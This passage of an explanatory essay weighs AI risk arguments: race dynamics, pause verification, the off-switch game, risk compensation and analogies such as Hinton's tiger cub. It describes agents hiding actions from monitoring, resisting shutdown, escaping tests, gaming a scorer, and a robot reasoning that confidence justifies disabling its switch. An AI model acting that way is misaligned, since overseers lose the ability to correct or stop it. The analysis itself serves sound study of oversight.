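People often describe such a race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks the race may be less hopeless. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

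Suppose the country assigns a value of 100 to a future it leads, 40 to a future its rival leads, 70 to a shared future and 0 to extinction. If both rush, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows the country's expected value in each case. If both hold back, for example, it is 0.9 × 70 = 63.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

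Each country's best choice is to do what it expects its rival to do, whether that is rushing or holding back. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. A government that announces that its rival will never cooperate may therefore cause the race it predicts.

Different values can turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the country thinks a future led by its rival is as bad as extinction, and values a shared future at 50, holding back together is worth only 45, while rushing alone is still worth 50. Leaders who don't believe in the risk of extinction would compare 100 with 70 and rush. Carlsmith acknowledges that some leaders may think this way. Trump, who has called the warnings "a hoax" and says that "whoever wins AI, wins", appears to be one of them, though he and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI safety,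 with the next exchange due in November.

Even governments that wanted to stop would have to check on each other. Carlsmith thinks computing power is the best thing to check first, because the most advanced chips depend on a few companies and large data centres are hard to hide. Better algorithms are much easier to develop in secret. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if a leading country paused, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years (3.3 halvings), and one with a hundredth in about four and a half years. Progress might be slower during a pause, when fewer people would be working on AI, or faster if AI did the research.

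He therefore thinks that large countries could make a pause work for a few years but probably not for decades. He expects those first years to be the most valuable for safety research anyway. The rivals might still gain in other ways:

- Inspectors who decide whether a new system is safe may need to know how it works, and each country would fear that the inspectors would pass its secrets to the other.
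- If democracies stop and authoritarian governments don't, the latter could gain lasting military and economic dominance.
- Chips and ideas may accumulate during a pause, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when it ends. A car that has stopped has to accelerate again from zero.

Carlsmith also worries that an international body strong enough to enforce a pause could itself become dangerously powerful. He is more optimistic about rules within a single country, where a regulator can approve products without making them, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Such rules would solve the rivalry problem between Anthropic and OpenAI, but not between the United States and China.

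### What does a delay cost?

If a safe superintelligence would cure diseases and prevent disasters, people will die while they wait for it. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that, for people alive today, superintelligence is worth delaying by a few years at most. Bostrom argues that this holds even if the initial risk that superintelligence would kill them is very high, because the value of waiting depends on how quickly that risk falls during the delay.

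About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent a year. Assuming a safe superintelligence would eliminate both dangers, another year of delay is roughly worth it for people alive today if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.75 percentage points, and for civilisation as a whole if it reduces that risk by more than 0.1 points.

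Suppose safety research reduces the risk by 2 percentage points in the first year of a pause, and the reduction halves each year after that. Someone who cares only about people alive today should end the pause after two years. Someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation should continue for five, because the reduction is 0.125 points in the fifth year but only 0.06 in the sixth. Neither calculation uses the total risk, so we can't tell how long a person thinks a pause should last just from their estimate that AI has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone.

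Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations and concludes that several years of delay would probably be worth it if countries could coordinate perfectly. But he criticises supporters of a pause who would keep it in place until somebody proved that AI was safe, because a pandemic or a nuclear war could happen while the world waits to remove the last fraction of a percent of AI risk.

### Can people switch off a running AI?

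In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing suggested people might keep intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Developers can still do this with models that run on their own computers, as long as somebody notices a problem. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this. Developers cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

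A driver can also fail to notice a danger in time, but a car never has a reason to stop the driver from braking, while an AI might have a reason to stop people from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model with one robot and one human to study when this would happen. Russell is a co-author, and the model is a mathematical version of his argument about machines with fixed objectives.

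The robot is considering an action that could be good or bad for the human. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Being switched off is worth 0. If the human is rational and knows whether the action is good, the robot's options have these expected values:

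- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Wait for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because the human will allow the action if it is good and prevent it if it is bad. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

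Now suppose the robot is certain the action is worth +10 and expects the human to switch it off by mistake one time in ten. Waiting is worth 9 on average and acting is worth 10, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch, even though it still wants only what is best for the human. Between these cases, the choice depends on how confident the robot is. The table assumes the human is wrong one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad.

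| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 |

In this example the robot stops waiting when its confidence reaches about 95 percent. This isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car has reliable information about what it should do, and the child is likely to press the switch for no good reason.

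A robot made as uncertain as possible would not be much use to people, because it would have little idea what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their results for fallible humans also depend on particular assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice without them.

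The main criticism is that the robot's uncertainty may not last. In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only by seeing whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. In the example with a 60 percent chance of a good action, a robot that could learn the truth this way would expect a value of 6, but only 4.6 if it relied on a human who is wrong one time in ten.

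*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a later version of the model, cites this difficulty as the "problem of fully updated deference". Once the robot has learned all it can about what people want, it learns nothing new from their objections and has no reason to obey them. If what it learned is wrong, nobody can correct it, even though the switch was meant for correcting such mistakes. The model also assumes that the robot wants to benefit people, which developers don't yet know how to guarantee in a language model.

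In some laboratory tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though researchers disagree about whether this was self-preservation or a result of confusing instructions.

The off-switch game therefore gives some support to both Russell and LeCun. LeCun believes that designers can build AI that accepts correction, and the game describes one way to do it. But this method works only while the AI remains unsure of its objective and thinks people are good judges of what it should do, and both conditions become harder to maintain as the AI becomes more capable than people.

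### Do good brakes let a car go faster?

Supporters of AI safety sometimes say that a car with good brakes can go faster. They hope to reassure people who think that safety and progress are opposed. The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the same point about cars in 1942 to argue that some restrictions on competition help an economy grow.

The stopping-distance formula confirms that better brakes let a driver go faster. If they raise the deceleration from 7 to 10 metres per second squared, a driver who can see 50 metres ahead can go at 72 km/h instead of 65 and still stop within that distance. But at 65 km/h, the better brakes would have stopped the car in about 43 metres, and the driver gives up that whole reduction by going at 72. The saying therefore covers two different benefits, speed and safety, which the driver has to trade off against each other.

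Psychologists call this *risk compensation*. The classic evidence comes from a study of taxis in Munich in the 1980s, which the psychologist Gerald Wilde describes in his book *Target Risk*. Some of a company's taxis had anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. The rest were the same except for the brakes. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without. Observers who rode in the taxis found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

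Taxi drivers may not be typical, since they earn more by driving faster. In a 2009 study for the American road safety agency, Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang found that anti-lock brakes reduced passenger car crashes by about 6 percent overall but had almost no net effect on fatal ones. Drivers probably compensate less for devices they seldom notice, such as automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is close.

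AI companies resemble the taxi drivers more than ordinary motorists, because they too earn more by going faster and know exactly which safeguards they have. A company with better monitoring may feel able to train a more powerful model or give its agents more freedom. This isn't necessarily wrong, since a safety checkpoint is meant to let a company continue once it has met the standard. OpenAI resumed training in October because it believed its defences had improved. But to judge whether the risk has fallen, outsiders need to know how much more capable the new models are, as well as whether the safeguards are better.

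Another version of the saying is that going without brakes will slow AI down in the end. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) warns that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke a public backlash and excessive regulation. Bengio and Russell make the same argument by comparing AI with nuclear power. This argument gives companies a selfish reason to be careful, but a weak one for any single company, because a backlash would hurt all of them while the extra sales from moving fast go to the company that took the risk.

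The Munich study also suggests how to make drivers use better brakes for safety. In its fourth year, the taxi company made drivers pay part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records. Accidents fell sharply among taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, and the researchers attributed the fall to the new rules. Bengio wants governments to make AI companies liable for harm in a similar way, and Sacks believes they already face enormous liability if their products enable a serious cyberattack. Liability could make companies more careful about accidents of that size, but it would do less to prevent extinction because no one would be left to sue.

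## Should AI risk be argued by analogy at all?

Comparisons of AI with asteroids, fire and cars are each apt in some ways and misleading in others, so perhaps the debate would be better off without them. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argued for something close to this in 2024. He accepted that analogies help to explain ideas and convey how the speaker sees something, but he thought that people who discuss AI risk constantly mistake them for arguments, and often intend them as arguments.

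He listed ten examples, including comparisons of AI to an alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus and a sorcerer's apprentice. He wrote that listeners learn almost nothing from them about how a real AI would work, yet come away feeling that they have a model of one. Someone who hears "alien" may picture a creature bent on conquest, even if the speaker only meant that AI will be hard to predict. The crime experiments give this worry some support, though the effects were small.

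### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Barnett also thinks people choose analogies for the feelings they evoke. On a podcast, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear its owner's face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever.

The chimpanzee is a fair choice if Cotra wanted to show only that misalignment, in which an AI pursues something its designers didn't intend, is possible. One violent chimpanzee is enough to disprove the claim that a well-raised creature can never be dangerous. To show that misalignment is plausible, she would need a reason to think that AI resembles a chimpanzee more than a retriever.

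Barnett makes the same point about evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people today use contraception, so a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Some researchers expect AI training to go wrong in the same way. Barnett asks why they don't compare training with what one person learns in a lifetime. He also cites another AI researcher, Quintin Pope, who objects to using evolution to predict that a trained model will behave differently once it leaves its training environment. People today didn't grow up in prehistoric surroundings and then move to modern ones. They learned from modern surroundings, so they are more like a new model trained on new data than an old model in a new place. Pope's objection counts against that prediction, but not against the simpler point about contraception.

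### What Barnett's critics replied

Barnett wanted people to replace analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. Several readers replied that nobody has a tested theory of how a superintelligence would behave, so the alternative to an analogy is often just an intuition. Barnett had described his own expectations as a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. He imagined AIs designed to fill human roles, which would learn from human writing and live and work among us.

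Readers pointed out that this passage also makes a comparison. It sounds like a description of children growing up in a community, and the word "straightforward" favours a steady trend over an accelerating one without giving a reason. Barnett answered that he had meant the passage to be evocative, not an argument, and he added a paragraph to the essay to clarify this. Still, he had found it hard to describe future AI without making it sound like something familiar, and critics can at least challenge a comparison that is made openly.

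Other readers said people should judge the point being made, not the thing AI is compared with. A physics textbook may compare an electromagnetic field to a shaking string, and it doesn't matter that a field can't tie up a parcel. By this standard, Cotra's chimpanzee analogy is a good answer to someone who thinks kind treatment guarantees a kind AI, but a bad way to estimate the chance of an attack.

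One reader suggested that people always present a rival analogy with their own and explain where AI lies between the two. Someone who hears about the chimpanzee and the retriever together will probably ask what makes one more dangerous than the other, which is also a useful question about AI. But the speaker also chooses the rival, and may choose a weak one. On the podcast, Cotra offered Google Maps as what unworried people have in mind. She then rejected the analogy because programmers decide how map software will behave and write it to do that, which isn't how they make a language model. Barnett agreed that the analogy was bad, but said that well-informed optimists don't think of AI that way.

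### Earlier warnings

Barnett criticised Yudkowsky's analogies, among others, but Yudkowsky had given a similar warning himself in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008). He mocked people who built a neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells, and expected it to be intelligent because the brain is a network too. He called this "science by voodoo doll" and pointed out that earthworms also have neurons. A computer chip adds numbers because of how its transistors work, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. Its designers could prove that it will add even if no abacus had ever existed.

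In *Failure By Analogy*, from the same year, he suggested asking how shocked you could fairly be if reality didn't match the analogy. Inventors who built machines with flapping wings because birds flap theirs had no right to be shocked when the machines didn't fly. The Wright brothers also looked at birds, but they then calculated how much lift their wings would produce, and the calculation didn't depend on birds.

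Yudkowsky's main example has aged badly. He had said that developers would need to be able to explain intelligence before they could build it, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and their developers built them without being able to do so. He was right that a resemblance to the brain didn't prove that networks would work, but it was a good reason to try them, and they did work.

Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that no feature is superficial in itself. If you compare a hammer with a mask of similar colour and texture, you learn how the hammer would look on a wall, but not how hard it is to carry.

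Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, criticised the popular metaphors one at a time in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023).

| Metaphor | What Barak accepts | His objection |
|---|---|---|
| A parrot that repeats text | Training does reward imitation | Slightly better imitation can bring much greater ability |
| A blurry copy of the web | The model is far smaller than the web | 100 million people used ChatGPT although they had the original |
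| A genie that takes wishes too literally | People can seldom say exactly what they want | Machine learning has well-known remedies for this |
| A new species | Some future AI may act like an individual creature | Most AI need not, because intelligence doesn't require having goals |

He supports the first objection with figures for two versions of GPT-3, an early language model. The larger version was only slightly better at parroting text, giving the correct next piece an average probability of about 18 percent, compared with 14 percent for the smaller version. But it got 94 percent of three-digit subtractions right, while the smaller version got 9 percent.

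Barak's objection to the genie analogy looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to satisfy an automatic scorer. If the remedies were as good as he suggests, OpenAI, as a leading developer, would presumably have applied them.

He also found fault with a comparison he likes, between AI training and human learning. It suggests that a model should learn better if it gets easy material first, as children do at school, but he had yet to see a convincing demonstration of this. He advises limiting each comparison to a particular aspect of AI.

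### Sceptics argue by analogy too

Ng's analogy between AI risk and overpopulation on Mars is persuasive because nobody lives on Mars. If superintelligence is equally remote, Ng can give his reasons for thinking so without the analogy.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful comparison, between AI and electricity. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to adopt a new technology and rearrange their work around it. This explains why electricity took so long to affect the economy. But it covers only harm from widespread use, and most of the agents' activity in the July attack came from a research model that no customer had ever used.

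An essay in the magazine Persuasion responds to the fear of an AI that programs itself. Programmers once wrote every small operation in a notation called assembly language. Later languages let them leave out more and more detail, and now they can instruct a computer in ordinary English. The essay concludes that a computer that programs itself is merely the last step in this development. But at every stage so far, a person has decided what the program should do. People who worry about self-improving AI fear a system that decides this for itself, and the history of programming languages has no example of such a system.

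### A test for both sides

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a test for analogies that applies equally to warnings and reassurances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has two conditions. First, in the case used for comparison, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected to the outcome. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could exist in the case being judged, which means that no known difference breaks it.

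Judges reason in a similar way. In 1932 Britain's highest court held a manufacturer responsible for the illness of a customer who drank ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, partly because the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not cover a worker injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about the defects. A crane is more like a lift than ginger beer is, but the outcomes depended on whether the victim could have checked for the danger.

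In mathematics, people can apply the test exactly. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. One proof about rectangles relies on the fact that if positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. The two sides of a rectangle add up to half the perimeter, and their product is the area. So the question is whether a box also has a fixed sum and a matching product. If its edges are *x*, *y* and *z*, it has three different faces, with areas *xy*, *yz* and *zx*. These add up to half the surface area, which is fixed, and their product is

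xy × yz × zx = (xyz)²

The product of the areas of the three faces that meet at a corner is the square of the box's volume. For a fixed surface area, the volume is therefore largest when these faces have equal areas, which makes the box a cube. The analogy holds because everything the proof needs has a counterpart in the box.

Nobody can prove anything comparable about superintelligence, but people can ask similar questions:

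1. What exactly is the conclusion, and how strong is it?
2. Which features of the source work together to produce the outcome?
3. Does AI have each of these features, lack it, or does nobody know?
4. If AI lacks one, could something else have the same effect?
5. Is there another source that shares the same features with AI but has a different outcome?

The strength of an analogy also depends on whether the shared feature helps or hinders the outcome. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that there might be simple life on Mars, which is also cold. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer, even though that made it less like Antarctica.

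### Hinton's tiger cub

As Nolan reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton told CBS that humanity is like someone who owns a tiger cub. The owner should worry unless they can be very sure that it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Hinton called this the best way to understand the situation "emotionally", so he partly wanted to convey a feeling. But "you should worry" is also a conclusion, though a modest one, since he doesn't claim that the tiger will attack.

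| Why the cub is dangerous | Is this true of AI? |
|---|---|
| It will become much stronger than its owner | Probably, if companies keep training stronger models |
| It has inherited a hunter's instincts | No, but training might produce dangerous aims |
| Its behaviour now doesn't show how it will behave as an adult | Possibly |
| Its owner may fail to keep it locked up | Yes, to judge by the agents that have already escaped from tests |

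A tiger cub grows whether or not its owner wants it to, whereas a company can choose not to train a more powerful AI model. This difference doesn't make Hinton's worry unreasonable, because companies are training more powerful models.

The difference in instincts looks more serious. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun says the wish to dominate comes from evolution and belongs to social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are clever, he says, but they aren't social and have no desire to dominate anybody. Yet tigers don't live in hierarchies either, and they are still dangerous. An AI could likewise do harm without wanting to dominate anyone. Russell describes one way this could happen in his argument about machines that avoid being switched off, and the agents in July caused damage while trying to get a good score. Nobody knows how likely a superintelligence is to be dangerous without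 an instinct to dominate.

The comparison is weakest where it assumes how the cub will turn out. People know that a friendly tiger cub can become a dangerous adult because they have seen what adult tigers do, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. By calling the animal a tiger, Hinton assumes what people disagree about. A fairer analogy is a person who finds a cub of an unknown species and knows only that it will grow bigger than they are. They should also worry, at least enough to find out more before letting it near their children, but they couldn't say how likely it is to attack.

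A golden retriever puppy is the obvious alternative analogy. It is also friendly when small and grows much stronger, but people have bred dogs to live with them for thousands of years. Barnett thinks AI training is more like breeding than like taking a chimpanzee from the wild, because developers select for the behaviour they want. Breeding can work quickly. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues bred only from the tamest foxes, and by the tenth generation 18 percent of the pups sought out people much as dogs do. But the foxes didn't know what the experimenters were looking for. Some AI models can tell when people are testing them, so developers might select a model that behaves well only in tests.

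Hinton's tiger comparison therefore passes the test if he means that friendly behaviour from a weak AI isn't enough to make people sure how a strong one will behave. It doesn't support his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will take over, which he didn't base on the comparison.

### LeCun's jet engines

LeCun has told several versions of his story about jets. A slide in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. TechSpot quotes a version set in 1930. His point in both is that nobody had invented the turbojet yet. In the version he told TIME, people build the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and put a thousand passengers on it without testing it first. He says nobody would be that stupid, and that it took decades of careful engineering to make airliners as safe as they are.

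The version in TIME is a prediction that engineers will make AI safe, as they made jets safe. Whether it is too early to work on AI safety is a separate question.

Efforts to make jets safer have succeeded. According to MIT News, in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, the worldwide risk of death on commercial flights fell about 39-fold in half a century, from 1 in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

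This was possible because engineers could run an engine on a test stand before anyone flew with it. A crash killed at most a few hundred people, investigators could examine the wreckage, and governments could ground every aircraft of the same type. In 1954 two Comets, the world's first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other and killed 56 people. Britain grounded the Comet. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal cracked, and manufacturers everywhere learned to guard against metal fatigue.

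AI developers test their models too, but a model, unlike a jet engine, may behave differently when it is being watched. Outside researchers could investigate the July attack, but no authority can ground every copy of a model, especially one that people have already downloaded. As with fire, the crucial feature is that each crash left nearly everyone alive to learn from it. Aviation's record can't show whether this will continue to be true of AI failures.

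The comparison therefore supports LeCun on systems like today's, but on superintelligence only if people can survive its first serious failures. He thinks they can, because he expects developers to start with weak systems and improve them gradually. That argument is about AI and doesn't depend on the comparison with jets.

TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's air safety killed thousands of passengers. The more closely AI resembles jets in this respect, the less reassuring LeCun's comparison becomes. He could reply that flying was worth those deaths, but he would then be defending a technology with many fatal accidents rather than a safe one.

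Neither Hinton nor LeCun can show by analogy how a superintelligence would turn out. Hinton's comparison is stronger only because he claims less. If he had said that AI will kill people because tigers do, he would have lacked evidence for his claim, as LeCun does.

### When does an analogy become evidence?

A tiger, a retriever and a jet are each a single example, and someone who disagrees can always find another. As with past technologies, examples are evidence of how often something happens only if someone collects all the relevant cases before counting the outcomes. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky accepts that this method works for predicting when people will finish their Christmas shopping, because the causes are much the same every year. He thinks it is especially likely to fail when people have a motive to prefer one set of cases to another.

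Even an honest count depends on the choice of reference class. One of Barnett's critics objected that the golden retriever is a more selective example than the chimpanzee, because people have domesticated very few of the world's species. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond counted the large wild mammals that people might have domesticated. He included only land-dwelling herbivores and omnivores that weigh more than 100 pounds on average, which excludes tigers.

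| Region | Candidate species | Domesticated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurasia and North Africa | 72 | 13 | 18% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 51 | 0 | 0% |
| The Americas | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Australia | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| World | 148 | 14 | 9% |

Someone who wants to know whether people can tame a powerful creature could reasonably use the world figure of 9 percent, which counts species, or could just as reasonably count individual animals. Livestock vastly outnumber large wild mammals, so more than 90 percent of the large land mammals alive today are domesticated. The second rate is ten times the first, although both counts include every relevant case.

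Which one suits AI depends on whether the next model is more like a new species or a new calf. If developers train it in much the same way as the last one, and it is only slightly more capable, it is like a calf from a tame herd. If it is far more capable or has a new design, it is more like a species that nobody has kept before. A person who isn't sure can combine the two rates. If *w* is the weight they give to the new-species view, and they take 90 percent as the rate for individual animals, the combined rate is

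w × 9% + (1 − w) × 90%

The rate is 74 percent if the weight *w* is 0.2 and 25 percent if it is 0.8. Both calculations use the same data from Diamond, so the difference comes entirely from a judgment about AI. Anyone who uses such figures should give the range and explain the weight, not just report the rate they prefer.

The counts also measure something slightly different from safety. Diamond explains that some species were not domesticated for reasons unrelated to danger. Elephants, for example, grow too slowly to be worth breeding. And some domesticated animals, such as bulls, can still kill people. The bigger problem is that every animal in both counts is less intelligent than the people who tried to tame it. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than the people trying to control it, and there are no past cases of that to count.
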